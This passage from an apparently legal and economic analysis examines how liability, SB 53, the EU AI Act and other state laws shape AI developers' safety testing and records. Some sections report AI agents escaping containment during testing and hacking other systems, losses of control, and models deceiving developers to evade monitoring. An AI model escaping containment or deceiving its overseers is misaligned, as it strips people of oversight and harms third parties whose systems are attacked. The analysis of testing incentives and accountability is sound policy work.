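SB 53 applies most fully to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. If they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years, so a plaintiff knows that an unredacted copy exists. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

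SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many of the 80-odd incidents in California's suit may therefore not have required a report. The 15-day reporting deadline also runs from the incident's discovery, and KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The title page of California's complaint names the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53.

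The published framework may be the more useful part of SB 53, because the law requires large developers to follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog argued that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required for systems with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Such disputes depend on test results because they concern which capabilities the developer measured and whether the scores crossed a threshold.

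SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A state that can use either law may prefer the older Unfair Competition Law, which has no such exception.

New York's law is similar, with a shorter deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An auditor's report could be valuable evidence because someone outside the company wrote it. But audits of this kind normally check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer could pass every year without testing how its chatbot treats a suicidal user.

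Private plaintiffs can read whatever developers publish, but they can't get SB 53's incident reports or internal-use summaries through a public records request because the law exempts both. That exemption limits what the government must release but does not create a privilege in a lawsuit. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves litigants' discovery rights, so a plaintiff can ask the developer for its own copy of a report and the records behind it. Plaintiffs should be able to seek New York's reports and Illinois's audits the same way unless a statute expressly makes them privileged. These documents will rarely contain much that helps a family suing over self-harm, but they might contain all the evidence needed by a company whose computers were hacked by an escaped agent.

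### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for developers of the most capable models. Developers in this stricter group must evaluate their models, document their red-teaming, reduce risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, including a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one person's death or serious harm to health. A chatbot's part in a suicide might therefore require a report in Europe, though the developer could dispute whether the chatbot's reply was a malfunction and whether it contributed to the death.

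Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand a developer's test documentation, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the model's code if necessary. This testing could produce records of evaluations that the developer neither designed nor selected. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million if it responded to the Commission the way California says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas.

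According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped containment during testing and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Commission has not announced a formal investigation of either company.

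Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could use. It is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because the 15 attorneys general wrote that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an "unreleased" model. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to manage risks from those models' "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The EU's courts would have to settle the question if a developer challenged a fine.

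The Commission must keep trade secrets and other confidential information from its inquiries private. EU law lets the public request Commission documents, but the Commission can refuse to protect business interests or an investigation, so a family probably could not get test records that way. A published decision would be more useful. If the Commission found that a developer had broken mandatory safety rules, a European family could cite that finding under the new Product Liability Directive, which lets a court presume a defect when a product breaches safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

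## Judging whether lawsuits discourage candid testing

A developer's lawyers must now assume that families, attorneys general and regulators will ask for its test records, and they may conclude that keeping fewer would be safer for the company. Judges have mostly doubted that companies behave this way. The court in *Dowling*, the cruise ship case, pointed to companies' other incentives to look for hazards, and the court in *Ault* doubted that a mass producer would skip a repair just to keep it out of evidence. Economists have identified conditions under which those judges would be wrong, and researchers have found lawyers cutting material from technical reports in another industry, but there is little evidence from AI companies.

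### Four possible effects

People usually call this worry a chilling effect, which covers four things a developer might do: run fewer tests; run as many but avoid the subjects or long conversations most likely to go badly; run the tests but write less down; or record everything but publish less of it.

Users lose most when a developer stops testing or avoids testing certain subjects, because nobody finds the danger. If engineers run a test, fix the problem and write no report, users are still safer, but a family suing over an earlier death loses a piece of evidence. If the developer leaves a result out of the system card, users get no warning, but the family can still request the result in discovery.

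| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests | Fewer runs or staff hours per release, in logs and budgets | Engineers merged several tests into one |
| Narrower tests | Drafts of a test plan from which someone removed a subject after legal review | The subject moved to another team's tests |
| Less written down | Runs in the computing logs with no matching report; instructions to discuss results by phone | Staff had no time to write |
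| Less published | Results in internal files that the system card leaves out | Attack prompts that still work; trade secrets |

A count of tests before and after a lawsuit needs to be compared with a count for a risk that nobody was suing over. Suppose a developer ran 40 self-harm tests per release before the first suit over self-harm and 30 afterwards. If its tests for weapons advice, which no suit concerned, also fell from 40 to 30, the cause is probably something that affected both, such as a shorter launch schedule. If the weapons tests stayed at 40, the lawsuit becomes a much likelier cause, though press coverage of the death behind the suit will have begun at about the same time and could also explain the drop.

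### When ignorance is cheaper

The basic economic argument for liability is that it makes a company pay for the harm it causes. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates this with an accident that causes a loss of 100 and happens 15 percent of the time if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 percent. The cost of care plus expected losses is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best for society. A company under strict liability pays for both, so it will also choose moderate care.

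But the company has to know those probabilities first, and an AI developer learns them by testing. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) analysed the decision whether to gather such information. According to the summary by Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he showed that strict liability leads to the right amount of information-gathering, whereas under negligence the result depends on the details of the rule.

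A hypothetical developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot has a hazard. If the developer leaves the hazard in place, the hazard will cause $40 million in damages. A fix costs $10 million, and a test that would reveal the hazard costs $1 million.

- Test, and fix the hazard if it exists: 1 + 0.2 × 10 = $3 million
- Stay ignorant: 0.2 × 40 = $8 million

Strict liability therefore rewards testing, provided the developer pays for all the harm. But plaintiffs who have no test records may be unable to prove their case. If they win only 30 percent of the time against a developer that never tested, the developer's expected liability is 0.2 × 0.3 × $40 million = $2.4 million, which is less than the $3 million cost of testing. The expected harm is still $8 million, but injured users bear $5.6 million of it. The developer breaks even on testing when plaintiffs win 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent,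 of the time.

Nobody knows the real figure for AI developers. An expert can run the missing test years later if the model snapshot survives, and jurors may treat a failure to test as negligence, so a developer that skips testing still faces a substantial risk of liability. But some families never find the chats, and specific causation is hard to prove. A developer would have much more reason not to test if it could delete its old snapshots without penalty.

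Under negligence, the outcome depends on how the court judges a developer that didn't test its product. If the court asks only whether the developer responded reasonably to what it knew, skipping the tests costs nothing and running them costs $3 million. If it asks whether a reasonable developer would have tested, and here one plainly would have, skipping the tests again costs $8 million. Negligence can even encourage too much testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, who argued that companies may invest too much in information because meeting the standard of care frees them from liability altogether.

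Some hazards cost more to fix than the developer would pay in damages. Suppose the hazard, if it exists, is equally likely to cost $10 million or $100 million to fix. A developer that tests will fix the cheap kind, leave the expensive kind and pay the $40 million in damages. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = $6 million, which is less than the $8 million it would expect to pay without testing. But if jurors who see the test report add $40 million in punitive damages for a hazard the developer knew about and left, the expected cost of testing rises to $10 million. The developer then does better by not testing, so it also misses the hazard it would have fixed. In this example, not testing becomes the less expensive choice once punitive damages exceed $20 million.

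| Situation | Cost of testing | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always pays for the harm | $3 million | $8 million |
| Untested developer pays 30 percent of the time | $3 million | $2.4 million |
| Half of hazards too expensive to fix | $6 million | $8 million |
| The same, with $40 million in punitive damages for known hazards | $10 million | $8 million |

California law should make the case in the last row uncommon. A reasoned decision not to spend $100 million to avoid $40 million in harm may not count as despicable conduct, and avoiding a test for fear of the result can also lead to punitive damages. The developer can also warn users or keep minors off the product, which usually costs less than a full fix. Still, a lawyer advising the company before launch can't promise that jurors won't find the decision despicable.

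The calculation also leaves out the developer's other reasons to test. If the same test improves the product enough to earn $2 million, the net cost of testing and fixing drops from $3 million to $1 million, and not testing is cheaper only if an untested developer pays less than 12.5 percent of the time. This example puts numbers on the *Dowling* argument, which is persuasive for tests of how well a chatbot converses but less persuasive for a test of how it treats a suicidal teenager, because few customers will ever ask about that.

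Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that someone who can buy insurance may prefer not to know about a risk, even when finding out is free. An insurer charges an uninformed customer an average price, while a customer who investigates may learn that their risk is above average and pay more. The result depends on the customer disliking that gamble, so it probably applies better to a small chatbot company than to OpenAI.

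Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a similar conclusion about publication. In their model, companies investigate less when they must disclose what they find, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news. If disclosure is voluntary, they publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become only somewhat suspicious of a company that discloses nothing, since it may not have investigated. Similarly, a reader who finds no self-harm score in a system card can't tell whether the company withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

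The two economists found that the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky a product is. That assumption is unrealistic when the risk is a child's death. The economists also point out that the problem would disappear if regulators could order the right tests, but regulators know too little to do so. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

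### How lawyers changed data-breach reports

The best evidence that fear of litigation affects technical records comes from computer security. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who deal with hacks. They found that lawyers trying to keep findings confidential often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted their contact with the hacked company, and let few of its staff see the conclusions. Law firms also increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

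The three researchers and Rainer Böhme also wrote a companion study, *Lessons Lost* (Woods et al., 2023), which combined 69 expert interviews with data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check the findings. They reported that lawyers often slowed the response by adding contractual and communication steps, and that lawyers also advised investigators not to write down how to repair the damage.

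These reports cover breaches that had already happened. The finding about routine risk assessments is more relevant to AI developers, because those assessments resemble tests before a launch. In a passage quoted in FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told the researchers that they "explicitly tried to prevent" assessments showing glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels. The equivalent at an AI developer would be keeping a statement like "We can't ship this" out of a launch memo.

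The interviews are good evidence that lawyers get companies to write less down, but weaker evidence that companies investigate less, because a hacked company still has to get the hackers out. Interviews also can't establish how many companies follow a practice. Lawyers may not be the only cause of thin reports. Woods and colleagues found that insurers send the work to a few investigation firms and push down their fees, and investigators who are paid less may be more willing to skip the report. But the timing points to the lawyers. Courts ordered Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's to hand over their breach reports in 2020 and 2021, and the interviewees described a growing reluctance to create any.

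Lawyers would find it harder to do the same to AI tests. A forensic investigator delivers conclusions in a report, so a lawyer can remove most of the record with one request. An evaluation script saves every prompt and reply automatically, and engineers need those files to improve the next version. Lawyers could influence the summaries and memos much more easily than the transcripts. They would probably have the most control over a developer's review after a user's death, because it closely resembles a breach investigation.

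### The claims about Meta's research

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research on harm to young people. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, reports their allegations that Meta censored and blocked studies and required staff to delete research. Two of the six testified before a Senate subcommittee on 9 September. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to users of its virtual reality products, including millions of children. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage described leading research on youth safety in virtual reality before leaving the company in 2023.

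Savage said Meta explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. In an interview in Germany, a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said a supervisor ordered the recording deleted and the final report left out the allegation, according to PBS (2025), citing The Washington Post. Both researchers said Meta's lawyers discouraged and even threatened staff who wanted to collect such information, because the lawyers feared a paper trail that could create liability.

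Meta denies the accusations. In a statement quoted by the website techyes, its spokesperson Dani Lever said that the whistleblowers had cherry-picked examples "to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, connected with its virtual reality division. That figure is reasonable evidence against a claim that Meta stopped doing research, but it doesn't rebut Savage's claim, because a company could approve 180 studies and still keep its researchers away from the most damaging question.

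The allegations deserve some weight because named people made them to the Senate about their own work. The documents in the privilege dispute over Meta's research give some support to the allegations, although one judge found that Meta had kept the earlier versions of that work. But if Sattizahn is right about the German recording, no earlier version exists. Privacy law may sometimes require a company to delete a child's data, but that wouldn't explain why the report omitted the allegation. No court appears to have decided what happened.

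It is also unclear how much of this was about lawsuits. According to The Washington Post, Meta's lawyers began screening the research after leaked company studies led to congressional hearings in 2021. A company in that position would fear bad press and new laws as well as lawsuits, and would probably take the same precautions against all of them. The whistleblowers' claims also concern research on virtual reality and social media, so they are not evidence about how Meta tests its AI models.

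### What AI developers have published

No published survey appears to have asked testers at AI developers whether lawyers influence what they test or write down. No current or former employee appears to have testified that an AI developer dropped or narrowed a safety test for fear of a lawsuit. Outsiders must therefore rely on what the companies choose to publish, from which they can learn little about which tests were not run and almost nothing about what testers did not write down.

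OpenAI's publications give little support to the idea that lawsuits make developers avoid a subject. The Raines sued in August 2025. In October, OpenAI added tests of mental health and emotional reliance to its published results, and later system cards describe simulated long conversations about self-harm, the kind of conversation that the families accuse the company of neglecting. The suits may have prompted the tests, in which case liability had the effect that economists hope for. But press coverage could also have prompted them, or OpenAI may have planned them before the suits.

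Developers have also kept publishing poor scores that a plaintiff's lawyer could cite in a complaint, such as GPT-5 Instant's 27.3 percent on mental health and Opus 4.1's 36 percent when continuing real conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Both companies, however, published the poor score next to a much better one for a newer version. Opus 4.5 scored 70 percent, and OpenAI's October update scored 92.6 percent. GPT-4o's 73.5 percent also appeared in the card that introduced GPT-5. This is close to what Polinsky and Shavell would predict, because a bad result reflects well on a company once it has fixed the problem. Publishing a very poor self-harm score for the model it is currently selling, before it has a fix, would be a harder test of a developer's candour.

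OpenAI warned against reading the October scores as ordinary failure rates. These warnings are useful to the defence, and lawyers may have asked for them. But a careful statistician would have asked for them too, so they are not evidence for or against a chilling effect.

California's suit contains the most direct allegation of withheld results. OpenAI allegedly admitted to 80-odd losses of control after disclosing only 27. Even if the two figures count the same thing, the state hasn't shown that OpenAI withheld the others because it feared lawsuits. It may just as well have been embarrassed by them or thought them trivial.

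The evidence about repairs is slightly better. *Ault* lets California plaintiffs use repairs against a company in strict liability cases, yet OpenAI updated its default model less than six weeks after the Raines sued in San Francisco, and published how much the update had helped. One update under intense publicity can't settle the question, but it fits the *Ault* court's reasoning, because leaving the old version running would have exposed OpenAI to a new claim from every user it went on to harm.

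### Letting outside evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

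A company that mainly feared creating evidence would be unlikely to agree to this, since a plaintiff can subpoena an evaluator's notes. METR has already used its right to publish unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

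METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

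Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Its methods for speeding up research are valuable to competitors, and no family is suing over them. Earlier METR reports on less commercially sensitive subjects had fewer important redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In March, METR (2026) also read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review discussing what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

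Redaction hides text from the public but leaves the original intact, so a plaintiff could still ask Anthropic for the full version. But readers can't check a conclusion when its evidence is missing, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that its people are too close to the company. It quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons to be cautious about a favourable report but weaker reasons to doubt an unfavourable one, since friendship and fear of losing access would both push METR towards leniency. An evaluator could still soften its criticism in an unfavourable report, and outsiders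 couldn't tell.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The bigger difficulty in using these agreements as evidence is that METR's reports deal with sabotage, misaligned agents and the automation of AI research, while the families' suits deal with suicide and delusion. A developer could be open about dangers that nobody has sued over yet but guarded about those that have already brought it dozens of lawsuits. Someone would need the same access to its self-harm tests, including the drafts and the results it chose not to publish, to rule that out.

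### Competition, reputation and missing data

Competition alone can reduce testing. OpenAI allegedly rushed its GPT-4o tests into one week before the May 2024 launch, which came five months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. If the allegation is true, the rush can hardly have been a reaction to the wave of chatbot death suits, which had not yet begun. A short test schedule from 2026 would therefore not be enough for a plaintiff to conclude that legal advice caused it.

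Developers' fear of lawsuits is hard to separate from their concern for reputation because the same document can lead to both lawsuits and bad press. A memo saying that a chatbot encourages self-harm would embarrass its developer if it became public, even if no one could sue. Developers also have a security reason to publish less, since readers could use a detailed red-team log to attack the model.

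Researchers could separate these causes by studying a change in the law that leaves competition and publicity roughly as they were. The order to produce Capital One's breach report was such a change for security firms. A ruling that an AI developer must hand over its red-team logs would be another, and researchers could compare how that developer and its rivals recorded their tests before and after it. The new European disclosure rule is less suitable because developers generally test a model once for all their markets, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

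The San Francisco cases may produce the missing data. If OpenAI hands over its self-harm tests with dates, the families' experts can compare the monthly number of tests before and after 26 August 2025, when the Raines sued. OpenAI will also have to list the documents it withholds as privileged. If the list shows that test reports addressed to lawyers were rare before that date and common afterwards, it would be the first direct evidence that litigation changed how an AI developer records its tests. A protective order could keep both the test counts and the list from everyone outside the litigation.

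## Keeping honest test records and protecting them by law

However lawsuits affect testing in general, a developer has to decide how its staff record bad results, and its engineers need an accurate record to fix the fault.

### Before and during a test

The team should write down its question and its failure limit before the first test conversation. In the invented case, the question might be whether the launch version helps troubled teenagers hide self-harm, and the limit might be eight failures in 400 conversations, or 2 percent. If executives choose the limit after seeing 60 failures, nobody can tell whether they chose it for safety or to save the launch date. They may later have a good reason to change the limit, in which case they should record the old limit, the new one and the reason.

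Each test run should get a number before it starts. A register then lists the model version, system prompt, memory and filter settings, grader's instructions and result for every number, including runs that crashed, so a missing number shows that someone removed a run. An unsafe model can pass by luck. If the true failure rate in these conversations is 3 percent, the chatbot still has about a 15 percent chance of staying within the limit in one run of 400 conversations. If the team runs the test four times and keeps only the best result, the chance rises to about 48 percent.

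Engineers can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person use the fingerprint to certify that a copy is genuine.

### Rewriting a careless note

Suppose the leader of the red team sends its report to the vice president with this note:

> I reran the teen self-harm stuff. It's a total train wreck. The bot fails constantly and basically teaches kids to hide it. Shipping this would be negligent and parents will sue. I tossed a few bad ones that looked like glitches. Let's not put numbers in email. Someone should probably take a look before launch.

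An accurate version would be longer:

> From 3 to 7 March we ran test 31 on build 4.2, with the launch system prompt, memory on and the crisis filter off. Test 30 had crashed after 12 conversations, and we kept the transcripts. In test 31 we played troubled teenagers in 400 long conversations. We chose hard situations, so the result does not estimate how often ordinary users would meet a failure. The chatbot broke the self-harm policy in 60 conversations, or 15 percent. We had set a limit of eight on 24 February. The 60 include seven that I first deleted as glitches and have restored. In conversation 212, the chatbot helped a 15-year-old girl hide her injuries from her mother. I expect some teenagers to get seriously hurt if we launch this build, and I recommend that we don't. The vice president should record a decision by 14 March. We can retest within five days of any fix.

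The accurate note keeps the warning and adds the figures, the worst example and the deleted conversations, so it is no less critical of the company. It omits the word "negligent" because a tester usually doesn't know what other developers do or what the law requires. A tester who thinks the company is breaking the law should still report it in a separate message to the company's lawyers or a regulator. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation to a supervisor or a government agency. But the test results must stay in the ordinary file, since sending them to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged.

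The accurate note is stronger evidence for the parents because the vice president can't dismiss it as a tired colleague venting. Whether it also helps the developer depends on the next entry in the decision log, which should name the person who decided, give the reasons and any dissent, and later add the date and result of the retest. The note helps prove that the company took care if it delayed the launch by two weeks and the retest found six failures, but it helps prove conscious disregard if the vice president launched the build unchanged.

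### Euphemism, deletion and silence in court

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while driving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. That May, a consent order between GM and the federal road-safety agency disclosed a 2008 staff presentation on how to write up faults. It recommended "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and listed words to avoid, such as "deathtrap". If a family's lawyer found a similar list at an AI developer, they could present it alongside a launch memo that describes 60 failures as "an area for continued monitoring" and ask the memo's author who had suggested the phrase.

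Mild wording can also hide a danger from the people who should deal with it. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that engineers had classed the stalling cars as a customer convenience issue, so they did not treat the fault as urgently as a safety problem. His 2014 report also describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and nobody carried it out. Some staff took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. In a chatbot case, a company would find it hard to explain to jurors why it discussed a finding at four meetings without making a decision. The jurors may conclude that each manager hoped someone else would deal with it.

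Deleting records can count against a company even when it follows a routine policy. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), the plaintiff alleged that a rifle had fired when someone released its safety catch. Remington's policy was to discard customer complaints and gun examination reports after three years. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether three years was reasonable for those records, how many similar complaints the company had received, and whether it had adopted the policy in bad faith. A developer that keeps its passing scores for trend charts but deletes transcripts of failed tests as clutter would do badly under that standard.

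### What existing and proposed laws would do with the note

Lawmakers have tried several ways to encourage companies to look for faults and record them. The aviation, medical and road laws in the table do not apply to AI tests, so their rows are based on a hypothetical equivalent law for chatbots.

| Protection | Claims it reaches | The accurate note in the parents' suit |
|---|---|---|
| Accident-report bar (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)) | Damages suits | Usable; a government report that quotes it is not |
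| Patient-safety privilege (2005) | Nearly all court and agency proceedings | Hidden if staff wrote it only for a safety organisation |
| Road-safety data privilege (23 U.S.C. 409) | Damages suits over the place described | Usable if it comes from the team that wrote it for the launch |
| Texas's testing defence | The attorney general's suits under one law | Usable |
| Colorado's repealed testing defence | The attorney general's suits under one law | Usable |
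| RISE Act (federal bill) | Injury suits over professionals' use of AI | Usable; the boy was not a professional's client |
| SB 813 (California bill, as introduced) | Injury suits against certified developers | Usable, but the developer gains a defence |

### Barring the government's accident report

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates and reports on the probable cause. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), nobody may use any part of a Board report on an accident in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions. This rule keeps the Board out of disputes about blame. In *Chiron v. NTSB* (1999), a federal appeals court explained that the rule does not cover factual reports by the Board's investigators, who may also testify about what they observed.

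Suppose a similar board for AI studied the boy's death, quoted the red-team note and concluded that the chatbot's advice had contributed. The parents could still get the note from the developer and the facts from the investigators, but jurors would never hear the conclusion. The parents would lose a neutral expert view on specific causation, the hardest thing for them to prove. The rule would also stop the developer from using a report that cleared it.

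This rule covers only reports that the government writes, so a company can't use it to hide its own records. For the same reason, the rule would do almost nothing to make a tester more candid before a launch.

### Privileges for safety data

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals far more protection. A hospital can send analyses of its mistakes to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal health department. The analyses then become privileged, so patients can't obtain them in discovery or use them at trial, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The organisation compares reports from many hospitals and advises on prevention. A 2019 study by the department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. This finding reflects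 the participants' opinions, but it is better evidence than anyone has for a similar system in AI.

Congress tried to exclude ordinary records from the privilege. It never covers medical records or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from its reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organisation. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the privilege also doesn't cover incident reports required by state law.

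These limits would work less well for AI. When a hospital injures a patient, nurses see it happen and the chart records it, so the facts exist apart from the hospital's analysis. A red-teamer knows about a chatbot's failures only from the test. If a developer ran the test inside a protected reporting system, the transcripts, the scores and the testers' memories might all become privileged, and the parents could recover the facts only by running new tests on the model snapshot.

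A lawmaker copying the Act could prevent this by defining transcripts, scores and settings as original records that are always open to discovery. The parents would then get the first two paragraphs of the accurate note but not the third, in which the tester predicts injuries and recommends against the launch. They could still prove the defect, but would lose their best evidence of malice. The lawmaker could also end the protection if the developer didn't fix the fault or warn users within a set time, which the 2005 Act does not do.

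The road-safety privilege depends on why someone collected the data and who holds it. In 1996 Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington, for which the county had already sought federal safety money. Section 409 of title 23 protects reports and data that an agency compiles or collects to identify dangerous sites under that funding programme. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. A plaintiff can get an accident report from the sheriff who wrote it for police purposes, but not the copy that the public works department collected for its funding application. Plaintiffs are therefore no worse off than if the programme had never existed.

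By that reasoning, the parents could get the red team's note because it was written for a launch decision, even if the developer had also sent a copy to a government safety programme. A developer might still avoid disclosure by moving its only copy into the programme's files. A duty to keep the original where its author filed it would prevent this.

### Defences for companies that find their own faults

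A find-and-cure defence leaves test records open but spares a company some penalties for faults it finds itself. Texas has such a defence in its AI law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), which has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the Act, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

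Read literally, the sentence would excuse a developer that found a violation and didn't fix it. A separate section gives companies 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to fix a violation and explain in writing how they fixed it. A judge might read the two sections together, but the text of the defence doesn't require it. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2000 audit policy is much stricter. To avoid the punitive part of a fine, a company must normally disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60, and the policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm.

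Texas's defence would do little for the developer in the invented case. The law prohibits AI that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, and the note describes a fault that nobody intended. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured. The law creates no right for injured people to sue, but leaves their ordinary claims in place. It also doesn't keep the note secret, because the attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics and known limitations after a consumer complains. Texas also runs a programme that lets companies test AI without some licences, but according to the Texas Legislature, the programme cannot waive the ban on encouraging self-harm.

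Colorado's version was better drafted but never took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, it offered a defence in suits by the attorney general to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review. The company also had to follow a recognised risk-management framework. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that has no such defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* plays down the loss, arguing that companies need a defence less when their duties are clearer.

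The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it has little to do with a companion chatbot. Until the provision expires in 2030, companies have 60 days after a notice to cure a violation, but the attorney general can refuse the 60 days to a company that knowingly broke the law. This gives companies a reason not to test, because a company whose own tests revealed the violation may lose the 60 days, while one that never tested keeps them.

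The Colorado law expressly preserves product liability claims, and complying with it is not a defence against them. It also requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for three years, which would be useful in chatbot cases if the requirement applied to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it. According to LawFuel, a legal news site, a court has already paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

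### Federal and California proposals

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, is a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would apply to private injury suits. It would make a developer immune when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card with its evaluation methods, results and known limitations, along with the system prompt and other instructions that shape the product. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

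This bargain rewards developers for publishing faults instead of keeping them secret. If a therapist were using the chatbot with patients, the developer would have 30 days after discovering "a new and material failure mode" to publish it, or lose its immunity for later injuries that the delay caused. An injured patient could read about the published fault but could not sue the developer over it, leaving only a malpractice claim against the therapist. Because the 30 days run from discovery, a developer could avoid the deadline by not testing, unless a court found its ignorance reckless.

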